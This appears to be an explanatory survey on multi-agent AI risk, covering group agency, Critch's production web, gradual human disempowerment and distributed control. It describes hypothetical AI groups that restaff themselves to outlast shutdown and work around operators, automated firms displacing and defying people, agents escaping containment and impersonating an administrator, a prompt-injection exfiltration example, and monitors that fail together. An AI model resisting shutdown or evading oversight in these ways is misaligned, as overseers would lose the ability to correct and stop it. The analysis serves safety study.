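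List argues that group agents are real, and not just possible. He holds that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without ascribing goals to it, we have a provisional justification for thinking it has them. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as rational pursuers of profit, and political scientists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as players in a game. List adds that a firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested maximiser better than any person does.

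Economists have had a long time to learn which predictions about firms come true, but nobody has a comparable record for groups of AI agents. Until someone shows that a group's goals explain something that its members' goals and instructions don't, List's argument supports only the claim that such a group could be an agent.

### Capability without a shared goal

In AI safety, the worry is usually that simpler systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with capabilities and goals that none of them has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) proposes a formal test for such agents and traces the worry partly to Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler is an odd source for it, because most of what he says about systems of agents is evidence against it. He expects superhuman AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task, and argues in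 one chapter that such a collection is not equivalent to one agent maximising a single measure of value. He does include agent-like behaviour that emerges from the services among the risks, and he calls for further study of how to avoid it.

Part of Drexler's reason, quoted in the forum post *drexler on ai risk*, is that there is "no canonical way to aggregate utilities over agents". Suppose agent A values plan X at 10 and plan Y at 4, while agent B values them at 1 and 6. If we add the numbers, X wins by 11 to 10. But the scale for B's numbers is arbitrary. If we double them, B would still make the same choices, but Y now wins by 16 to 12. So we can't determine what the pair wants from the agents' preferences alone.

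Drexler also points out that rational agents can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available one. The post questions whether this holds for agents that reason differently about their choices. If two copies of an agent each recognise that the other will decide the same way, both may cooperate where ordinary self-interested agents would not. This seems right, but the argument is strongest for copies, and groups of copies are already the most like a single agent.

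*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, separates emergent capabilities from emergent goals. Hammond and colleagues called the discussion "quite speculative" and knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents at the time. Other writers do not separate capabilities from goals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, defines emergent collective agency as new collective "capabilities or goals", so a group could qualify by gaining a new capability even if it had no goals.

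The distinction is important to *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that are each limited but together have the full range of skills. They expect economics to push in this direction, because the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. The push should weaken as single models become cheaper and more general, though they think specialists may stay slightly cheaper.

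They illustrate the patchwork with a financial report. Agent A has agent B search for news and company filings, agent C extract figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D write code to analyse the trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

The group has a new capability, but it doesn't need a new goal to behave as it does in the example. Its behavior can be explained by A trying to produce a report and the others trying to do what A asks. If someone cancels A's task, the other three have nothing left to do.

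Tomašev and colleagues suggest, following List and Pettit, that groups of AI agents may have representations and goals distinct from their members'. Most of their argument doesn't depend on this. They would identify a patchwork AGI by looking for a network that routinely solves problems its members can't solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. A market could pass that test while everyone in it pursued their own interests, and they describe AGI of this kind as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. They rely on collective goals mainly when they discuss networks that hire people for narrow jobs. Such a network would still count as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the collective alone set the objectives, which requires the collective to have objectives of its own.

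Sometimes a group is capable partly because its members don't share a goal. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) describes collectives of AI agents doing research, which range from tight-knit teams to loose scientific ecosystems with competing aims. In an ecosystem, one group of agents might publish a finding to a shared database, and another group that hasn't seen how the first worked might try to replicate it. A single group goal would make this collective worse at science. For example, if all the agents answered to the same cautious manager, the manager might suppress a wild hypothesis before anyone had developed it.

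In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider groups of AI agents that are each already as capable as a person. They describe groups as one of four routes to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is more capable than large organisations of people. Their main example of a group agent is a fully automated corporation. Its AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the corporation would need fewer layers of management. In the extreme case, all the employees could be copies of one agent.

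A group of copies is more likely to share a goal, but it is unclear how much copies gain from working together. Human organisations benefit from doing many things in parallel and from having members who are good at different things. Genewein and colleagues think the efficiency gains of today's AI groups often come from parallel work, and they treat it as an open question how far near-identical models can benefit from differences in skill. So the groups most likely to share a goal may not be those with the most surprising new abilities, though a million copies working in parallel could be formidable even without such abilities.

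*From AGI to ASI* shouldn't count as independent support for the idea that these groups would have their own goals. Franklin is an author of both papers, and their passages on group agents share much of their wording and cite the same book by List and Pettit. Neither paper derives these goals from a model of how AI agents interact.

### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit thinks we lack a mathematical theory that describes a system and its parts in the same terms when it is useful to treat both as agents. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract wouldn't be enough, because a contract is not an agent and can't join a larger group the way a department can be part of a firm.

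Kulveit also wants the theory to allow for conflict between levels. A corporation may view the market differently from its employees, and it may have goals about them, such as making them more loyal. It may also gain agency by reducing theirs. A group that includes people could become better at pursuing its goals by leaving those people less room to pursue their own, which is easy to miss if we only ask whether a group agent exists.

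Kulveit compares the present state of the subject to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers knew a lot about strategy but had no common mathematics for it. A comparable theory is still an ambition, and he lists its requirements without offering a theory that meets them. One reader of the post doubted that the hierarchical framing was important but agreed that someone should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent, and sketched a very simple model.

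In the reader's example, two agents can each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. An observer can explain one agent's coin flip by supposing that it faces an opponent who would exploit a predictable choice. If both agents flip and the observer treats the pair as one agent, no opponent remains. The pair could have chosen any result it wanted, so flipping two coins isn't the single best option for any goal. The pair's behaviour therefore doesn't fit a goal, even though each agent's does. If both had chosen heads, a goal would fit the pair as well.

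### Stopping a group that replaces its members

After forty years, a firm may have none of its original employees but still have the same name, many of the same customers and a plan written by someone who has since died. A group agent made of AI systems could replace its members much faster, because starting another instance takes far less time than hiring and training a person.

A group of AI agents could resist shutdown even if none of its members did. Imagine a hundred agents working on a project, each of which stops as soon as it is told to. An operator stops ten of them. Another agent, whose job is to keep the project staffed, notices that work is going undone and starts ten more. It isn't protecting itself and has no attachment to the agents that stopped. A developer could test each agent for shutdown resistance, find none, and still be unable to stop the project by stopping agents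 one at a time.

So far this is only persistence. It would look more like resistance if the project also countered the operator's new methods of stopping it, for example by finding another account when the operator revoked the old one. Even then, the staffing agent might be the only one resisting. The operator could find out by stopping that agent. If the project then gradually stops, the operator had only that agent to worry about. If other members take over its role and keep finding ways around the operator, the case for saying that the group is resisting is stronger.

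Thornley's theorem about shutdown could apply to a group, because it concerns an agent's preferences and not what the agent is made of. But the group would have to meet the theorem's conditions, including transitive preferences, and a group that votes can easily fail to. Suppose three members vote on whether the group should run, pause or stop. The first prefers running, then pausing, then stopping. The second prefers pausing, then stopping, then running, and the third prefers stopping, then running, then pausing. By two votes to one, the group prefers running to pausing, pausing to stopping, and stopping to running. It has no settled preference about its own shutdown, so we can't use the theorem to predict what it would do. A better organised group might have a settled preference, and might then act to keep itself running even if every member was indifferent to being shut down itself.

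An organised group also depends on structures that an operator can attack. Firms usually end because they run out of money, lose a licence or can no longer honour their contracts, and rarely because all the staff leave on the same day. A group of AI agents likewise needs somewhere to keep its plans, a way to pass on work, and accounts that pay for computing. Taking these away could end the group even if its former members carried on separately. It is unclear how much of this structure a group needs to outlast its members. Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, finds that the collective in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents outlasted its members with "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation".

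### Whether group goals are only a manner of speaking

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, denies that group agents exist. On Spiegel's account, there are only individuals who have synchronised their behaviour, and it is a convenient abbreviation to say that a country is waging war, that Facebook broke the rules on privacy, or that a group wants something.

Spiegel draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, including his interpretation of how chimpanzees hunt monkeys. The chimpanzees coordinate their positions and appear to work as a team. But once one catches the monkey, each tries to grab it, which suggests that each was hunting for itself all along. It would also be easy to mistake several AI agents converging on the same target for a team, so it is worth checking what they do after one succeeds before concluding that they had a common goal.

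Tomasello contrasts the chimpanzees with people, who can hunt with a common goal and know that they share it. Spiegel accepts this, but denies that the common goal needs an owner beyond the people who have it. She compares groups to gases. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas much more briefly than an account of all its particles would, yet they reduce to the behaviour of the particles. She suggests that AI-assisted research could increasingly describe groups in terms of individuals too, even if the description became very long. Spiegel thinks the discursive dilemma shows that a group has failed to form a joint view. In her view, List and Pettit simply postulate a group mind to fill the gap.

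A functionalist can accept most of this and still believe in group agents. Temperature is real even though it reduces to the motion of particles. On a functionalist account, a group is an agent if it represents its situation, has goals and acts on them reliably. The fact that its members carry out all of its activity is no more of an objection than the fact that neurons carry out all of a brain's. Spiegel replies that the comparison with brains assumes what it needs to prove, because we have separate reasons to believe that people have minds and no such reasons to believe that groups do. This is a serious problem for the claim that a corporation has a mind in the way a person does, but it matters less if the claim is only that a group's goals are the best predictor of its behaviour.

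Spiegel's claim that individuals are the only thing we can intervene on is harder to defend. In the table's example, the company buys if the three purchasing agents vote on the premises, but not if they vote directly on the purchase. Changing the procedure therefore changes what the group does without changing any member's mind. With people, Spiegel can answer that a procedure is just something the members go along with and could refuse. But in a group of AI agents, a separate program may count the votes and place the order without any of the agents knowing that it exists.

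A related dispute is whether a group itself can be blamed. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. Theorists of group agency think the company itself should have been. Spiegel objects that punishing a company often hurts people who did nothing wrong, such as an employee who loses a job after a large fine. List agrees that something isn't necessarily fit to be blamed just because blaming it is useful. The usefulness of blame wouldn't prove that the group had a goal either, since a company can be blamed for an outcome it didn't aim for, as the ferry company didn't aim to sink its ship.

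For many groups of AI agents, Spiegel's way of describing them leaves nothing out. In the financial-report team, an operator learns no more from "the group wants to finish the report" than from "agent A wants to finish the report", and the first description is less helpful because it doesn't identify which agent to stop. The group-level description becomes useful when the same aim survives the loss of any particular member and the members' own aims no longer predict what happens next.

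## The view that control can be lost with no agent behind it

A group counts as an agent if it keeps pursuing an aim while its members come and go. On the third view, control can be lost without any such aim. An economy can keep moving towards an outcome while firms come and go, even though no firm, person or AI system is aiming for it. If people lost control of AI in this way, there would be no single system to switch off, and each system involved might stop as soon as someone told it to.

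### The production web

Andrew Critch set out the view in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a forum post built around a story. The story begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistant software, which studies a firm's cash flows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Firms that keep making these decisions themselves fall behind, so more and more firms hand them over to the software, and some replace their chief executive with it.

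Highly automated firms close deals faster than other firms and start to form their own economy. It includes materials, real estate, construction and utility firms, as well as manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this "production web" can run without input from outside companies. One of its firms develops an engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

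Up to this point most people have done well. Goods are so cheap that nobody can easily show a court that the firms are harming consumers. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records to trace. Board members can't tell whether their own firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

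Critch then retells the story with the parts rearranged, and every version ends the same way. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating, and governments demand detailed reports, but the firms move to countries with looser rules, and the stricter countries either relax theirs or lose importance. Some people in that version ask for a shutdown, but it doesn't happen because governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

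### An outcome without an author

These versions share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because the outcome doesn't depend on which participant does which job. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. If one firm refuses to automate, or a court closes it, a firm that has automated takes its customers. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, describes it in terms of roles, arguing that whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators explains the result better than anything a particular firm does.

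Critch uses the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. But the walkers all want to reach the restaurant, whereas nobody in the production web story wants it to end as it does. A seated crowd at a concert is a closer match. Someone near the front stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, and soon everybody is standing with much the same view as before. Replacing any one of them with somebody else wouldn't change the outcome.

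Critch advises against treating these processes as agents, because it would cause more confusion than it's worth. The strict sense of "agent" supports that advice, whether or not a market can be modelled as a single maximiser. Suppose a government made human oversight profitable, for example by charging unsupervised firms more for insurance than they save by dropping oversight. A group agent that aimed to push people out of the economy would look for a way around the charge, whereas competitive pressure would start to favour the supervised firms. Individual firms might still look for loopholes, but each would do so for its own profit.

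So a process like this can persist without resisting shutdown, as a weed does. But somebody or something in the story is defending those facilities, so it isn't a pure example of this. An agent-agnostic process can include agents, and they may resist shutdown for reasons of their own.

If particular agents cause the loss of control, the natural remedy is to give each of them a strong preference against pushing people aside, whereas if the process causes it, the remedy is to reduce competitive pressure or change the rules under which firms deal with one another. Critch thinks both are needed, and points out that some agent-agnostic processes are good, such as the routines that keep unusually reliable organisations running even when the staff change.

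### Selection with nobody selecting

A simple calculation shows how such a process can work. Suppose an economy has two sectors of equal size. In one, people oversee what the AI systems do, and it grows by 3% a year. The other has dropped human oversight and grows by 5%. After 50 years, the overseen sector is 4.4 times its original size and the other is 11.5 times. The overseen sector's share of the economy has fallen from half to 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 11.5), or about 28%, although nobody sought this, no firm changed its policy, and the overseen sector grew every year.

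The result depends heavily on how much growth oversight costs.

| Growth with oversight | Growth without oversight | Overseen share after 50 years | Overseen share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 28% | 13% |
| 4% | 5% | 38% | 28% |
| 4.9% | 5% | 49% | 48% |

If AI made both sectors grow ten times as fast, at 30% and 50% a year, the overseen share would fall to about a third in five years, leaving much less time to react than fifty years would.

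In the same example, closing individual firms achieves little. Suppose that after 50 years a regulator shuts down a tenth of the unsupervised sector and nobody replaces the lost firms. The overseen share rises from 28% to 30%, but five and a half years later it is back at 28% because the growth rates haven't changed. Equalizing the growth rates would stop the decline without closing any firms.

The shift is faster in Critch's story because firms also copy one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes this part of the process as "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each saving time or money. Once AI-run operations set the pace, a firm needs more AI to keep up, and eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking its collapse.

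A smaller share of the economy need not make anyone worse off. A commenter on *The Argument for Near Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* objects that "disempowerment" is often used for two very different futures. In one, people receive less than 1% of world income but live well and AI systems treat them decently. In the other, they are poor and oppressed. The growth example is consistent with both, because it shows only how people's share falls. Someone who expects the second future also has to explain why people couldn't protect their small share.

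### Would a loyal firm harm its owners?

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked at what point a firm aligned with its shareholders would act against them. Such a firm would also automate, join the production web and produce as much as it could. But he argued that competition determines only how firms produce, and the owners would still decide what to do with the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, a loyal AI chief executive would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. It would also have every reason to tell the board what was going wrong.

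Critch replied that the board would already have told the automated executive to check in less often, because meetings with humans are slow and rival firms have dropped them. Each board would prefer that all of them slowed down, but they fail to agree to do so, and each accepts a little less control than before. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of a misaligned system.

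Christiano seems right about the story as written, since Critch describes the firms' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned on business practices that worked during the early boom, and systems like that are misaligned. But a bad outcome doesn't require misaligned systems. Suppose there are twenty firms, each with a perfectly loyal AI executive. Each firm can switch to a dirtier process that earns its owners 10 units but does 1 unit of harm to the owners of every firm, including its own. Whatever the other firms do, switching leaves a firm's owners better off by 9. All twenty firms therefore switch, and each group of owners ends up with 10 − 20 = −10, even though no executive has disobeyed or deceived anyone.

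This is an old problem, and governments fairly often handle it by banning or taxing the dirtier process. Another commenter argued that they could do so here. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for about two fifths of the world's economy and a larger share of its computing industry, and the leading powers have used force for reasons much less serious than human extinction. The commenter also expected honest AI advisers to warn their leaders in time. Critch was less confident and suggested that each loss of control could be too small to prompt negotiations between governments, even though the losses add up.

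Much of the disagreement is about the size of the growth gap. Christiano thinks it costs very little to look after people, and gives the example of someone who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%. He estimates that the saver's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is closer to a third. Either way the decline is slow, as in the bottom row of the table. Critch worries about the early years, when firms that ignore human values might gain a much larger advantage. Nobody has measured how much human oversight would slow growth in an economy like this.

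### Institutions that needed people

The production web story is mainly about companies. Jan Kulveit, who wants a theory of agents made up of other agents, later helped extend the argument to the rest of society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). He and his coauthors begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well.

People influence these systems partly by steering them deliberately, through voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think the systems' need for people to keep them running matters more, and is easier to overlook because nobody has ever seen them run without people. If AI can do the work, that need goes away. Deliberate steering also becomes weaker, since a strike achieves nothing if the employer can run the factory without the strikers.

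Wages make up about 60% of US output and consumer spending about 70%. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because you have earned some yourself. If AI does the work, the money no longer goes mainly to workers, who then have less to spend. Firms have an incentive to switch because they can copy an AI system but not an expert, and they pay no payroll taxes on it. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes replacing workers even more attractive.

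The argument about culture relies on an idea from evolution. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, and harmful ones can spread very well. But a belief that destroyed the community holding it usually disappeared along with the community. Once AI systems can create and pass on ideas without people, that limit no longer applies. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, the erratic and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

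States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator has to avoid angering the security forces too much, and individual officers can refuse orders. A government with automated police and revenue from AI companies would have much less to fear from its citizens. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes, are the closest existing examples.

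*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison and adds that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a great deal of oil money on public services and jobs. The Gulf states are better evidence that people can live comfortably with little say over their government. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment" and reserve "absolute disempowerment" for cases in which people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

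### Why one system might not correct another

Kulveit and colleagues question the hope that these systems will keep each other in check. They argue that if the economy stops serving people and the state taxes AI companies to share out the money, the problem moves to the state. Citizens who live on government payments have lost their leverage as taxpayers, and the government has gained leverage over them. The token tax, which its supporters want governments to pass while they still have a reason to, would have the same drawback. It could keep people fed, but it would also make the government's income depend more on AI and less on its citizens.

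Influence can also spread in harmful directions. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Favourable laws and attitudes then bring in more profit. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the links between the systems carry good and bad influence equally well, not that influence always works like this. That claim is weaker than it may seem, because if the systems start out serving people, the same links could help to keep them that way. The outcome depends on how strong each effect is, which the paper doesn't estimate.

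Kulveit has called one common response a shell game. According to a commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, people who study one system assume that another, which they know less well, will solve the problem. An economist may trust the state to redistribute income, while a political scientist trusts voters to insist on it. Another commenter asks why modern economies support so many people who don't work if institutions look after only the people they need. One reply is that workers care about their parents and children. This explains a lot, but it also means that affection and law can protect people who aren't economically useful, at least while somebody who cares about them has power.

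Kulveit and colleagues' argument also depends on AI improving until it can replace people nearly everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that the gradual scenarios share. AI progress hasn't stopped so far, but if it did while hospitals or armies still needed many human workers, those workers would keep some of their bargaining power.

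### If people still own everything

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, gives the most detailed criticism. The post accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that they would therefore lose economic power, because by default humans would still own the companies, chips and land. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If they earn wages, competition among easily copied workers may drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy, because they could have AI invest for them.

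People's money would also keep them the main customers for culture, so books and films would still have to appeal to them. On the state, the author asks how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies could lose power if their own AI systems were loyal and truthful. These leaders are few enough to negotiate with each other, and they would know what was coming.

Kulveit replies that property rights are only as reliable as the state that enforces them. A co-author adds that people can survive losing their savings if they can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Staying rich through a technological upheaval is also hard, and many of England's landed aristocrats failed to do so during the industrial revolution. At the time of this exchange, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

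These are good reasons to expect most people to lose economic power, but weaker reasons to expect everyone to. Another commenter points out that a rule barring ordinary people from investing in private companies also bars AI systems, so the people who are allowed to invest would gain from it. The critic likewise concludes that, without misaligned AI, the argument as a whole leads to a few owners and officials holding power. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

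Kulveit answers that the few may hold power only in name. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs in the 13th century. The king then had a lot of say in spending the money. The authority still collects in the king's name, but the king now has almost no say. Kulveit expects AI systems in government to likewise serve the institution, whoever is nominally in charge.

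A commenter objects that English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war and James II was overthrown, so the history looks more like a violent AI takeover followed by some peaceful surrenders. The objection is historically sound, but Kulveit's other example is less vulnerable to it. Anonymous accounts run by people with very little money can influence what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer. So wealth doesn't guarantee control over culture, which in turn affects what the wealthy want.

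A co-author also suggests that leaders might give up power knowingly, without being tricked by their AI. Someone might accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over. Others would feel pressure to accept similar deals, because they need power now to have any later. Whether enough leaders would do this depends on what they want. The critic expects them to want to keep their power, and may well be right about most of them.

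If the critic is right about the outcome, humanity as a whole hasn't lost control of AI, but nearly every person has if control is the ability to set and achieve goals, as Chin and colleagues define it.

The critic would mostly wait until the problem appears, because a slow process gives people time to study it and powerful AI to help them respond. A simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues gives a reason for caution. In this model, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, because people are more productive at the tasks that remain. Wages then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone waiting for falling wages as a warning would first see them rise for several years.

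### A loyal AI for everyone

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI would solve this sort of problem. The commenter uses "corrigible" for an AI that works as an extension of its user, like prosthetic legs that let you walk by yourself rather than a sedan chair that other people carry. If everyone had such an AI, people would become more capable along with the technology and would have no independent machines to compete with.

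One of the paper's authors replied that even fully aligned personal AIs might fail to solve problems that require everybody to act together. If several small states in an arms race each had a loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race. But they might also rush to make binding threats first, and the states with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated agreement for fear that they would eventually lose their power under it. The author was not certain, and said the outcome depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

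The same author compares people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives, but these representatives spend time on the monkeys' interests, so they can't always earn as much as people who work only for themselves. Companies keep bidding for the land and the government keeps taxing it. Eventually even monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent.

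This is the growth example again, with the cost of representing monkeys in place of the cost of human oversight, and it has the same weak point. If representation costs almost nothing, the monkeys keep the forest for a very long time, and if their representatives helped write the tax laws, they might keep it for good. The monkeys also began with no power over the city, whereas people begin with all of the property and votes, so they could set rules before the competition starts. Corrigible AI would help people keep those rules, but they would still have to agree on them.

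### Models and measurements

Most of the modelling so far describes the process without testing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a flowchart in which capable AI leads to wide use, then to job losses, and then to people being unable to afford basic necessities. The flowchart is useful for finding places to intervene, but it doesn't give the probability of any step.

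*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) does contain equations, which define human economic power as the share of all labour income, including what AI labour earns, that goes to humans. In the model, human wages fall exponentially as AI does a larger share of the work, at a rate set by a constant. Human economic power therefore starts at 1, when people do all the work, and ends at 0, when AI does all of it. But the exponential fall is an assumption, so the model can't be evidence that wages would fall that way. The measure also leaves out income from owning things, which is the subject of the dispute about capital.

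*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, from how likely they are to lose it permanently. The debate often confuses the two. People might have little influence but good prospects of regaining it, or plenty of influence that they are about to lose for good. The paper also notes that dependence on AI doesn't have to lead to disempowerment. The scale is meant as conceptual shorthand, and putting a number on a real society would require deciding which kinds of influence matter.

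Kulveit and colleagues suggest more practical indicators, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much widely read or watched material people still create. For politics, they propose measuring the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. Any of these could change for harmless reasons. A company may let AI choose its suppliers because its directors want to spend their time on other work, and they may be able to reverse the decision the next day.

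The largest study of real use looks at individuals instead of institutions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Losing a skill didn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered on this definition.

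Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users asked dozens of times for the exact wording of romantic messages and seemed to send what they got. A few later regretted it. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed.

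The study measured the potential for harm because a chat transcript seldom shows what the user did next. A person who takes bad advice about a relationship hasn't lost influence over the economy, but the study proposes that the workplace could connect the two kinds of harm. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the teams' work reflects their members' values less well, then more of society's important work will drift away from what people want, even before AI works independently.

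Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues had flagged as potentially disempowering. Of their results, this is the most relevant to an agent-agnostic process, because a company that trained its models to earn approval could make them more disempowering without intending to, and a competitor that refused to train this way might lose customers.

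## The view that spreading AI across many systems keeps it controllable

The companies competing for users' approval have owners and answer to courts and regulators. People who hold the fourth view give this more weight than people who hold the earlier views do. They expect AI to consist of many separate systems, which they think would be easier to control than one very capable agent. They say people can limit what each system does, set some to check others, and replace one that misbehaves without losing the rest.

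### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler argues that people value AI for the jobs it does, such as designing a spacecraft or driving a car, and that few of these jobs need an agent with open-ended goals. A translation system's goal is only to translate the sentence it is given, however intelligent the system is. Acquiring resources or guarding an off switch would be wasted effort, and training that penalises waste should tend to remove such behaviour.

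Thornley's theorem assumes that an agent loses nothing by interfering with the shutdown button. One of Drexler's services would have to use time and computing power to interfere, which could easily be more than it needs for the few seconds of work that a shutdown would interrupt. This partly answers the theorem, but the answer is weaker for a service that runs a project lasting months.

Drexler was writing in 2019, before general-purpose language models became the basis of so many AI products. The same model may now translate contracts, write code and look for fraud. Often only its instructions and permissions keep it to one job.

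In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately build limits into AI agents. They call an agent bounded if its information, design, resources or permissions keep it from fully achieving some set of goals. A calculator, for example, does the arithmetic it supports as well as anything can, but it can't prove a theorem.

One of their examples is an office assistant. If a single agent can read private files, browse untrusted websites and send messages outside the company, a malicious web page could instruct it to send the files to a stranger. If no one agent has all three permissions, the attacker also has to get past the boundaries between agents.

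Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system will have less general ability for the same computing power. They also accept that useful and dangerous abilities can be hard to separate, since an agent that plans well can also plan harmful actions. In those cases they would separate the ability from the authority to use it, so that one agent proposes an action and another agent or a person approves it.

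### Owners, laws and the word "rogue"

Hyland and colleagues also point out that people have long experience regulating markets and institutions, but very little steering large single models. If an AI purchasing agent defrauds a supplier, the supplier can sue the firm that deployed it and a court can freeze the firm's account, and neither has to understand the agent's weights. With narrower agents, inspectors could also certify each component separately, as they do in aerospace and medicine.

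Firms already know how to give each role only the permissions it needs, and how to stop the person who requests a payment from approving it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends extending these practices to AI agents, but notes that, unlike employees, agents aren't deterred by the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit, and may not exist for long enough to be worth punishing. It therefore calls for an identifiable person or organisation to answer for each agent.

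Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures important issues. Responsibility is surely one of those issues. The article describes three incidents in which agents got out of the environments meant to contain them, and OpenAI seems to have known about one of them many months before the public did. Readers of a story about a rogue agent can easily forget to ask about that delay.

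The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made a similar argument in 1996, when she listed blaming the computer among the barriers to accountability. She also listed the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contributed to a harm. Tomašev and colleagues expect large networks of AI agents to have this problem too. So spreading AI across many systems gives the law more parties to act against, but can make it harder to tell which of them is at fault.

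The objection to the word "rogue" is right about responsibility, but it doesn't help predict how the agents will behave. In one of the incidents Techdirt describes, agents impersonated a website's administrator by registering a nearly identical name with one Cyrillic letter. Anyone trying to stop such agents would want to know what they might try next, whoever is liable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses words such as "colluding" only for patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying intent or moral agency, which seems a sensible compromise.

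### Five monitors

Suppose five AI monitors watch a payment system and each misses 10% of faults. If they fail independently, the probability that all five miss the same fault is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so the group is far more reliable than any single monitor.

Now suppose a shared flaw makes all five monitors miss the same 5% of faults. Each monitor still misses 10% in total, so testing any one of them would give the same result as before. But the five together now miss at least 5% of faults, 5,000 times as many as before. Adding a sixth monitor with the same flaw would hardly help.

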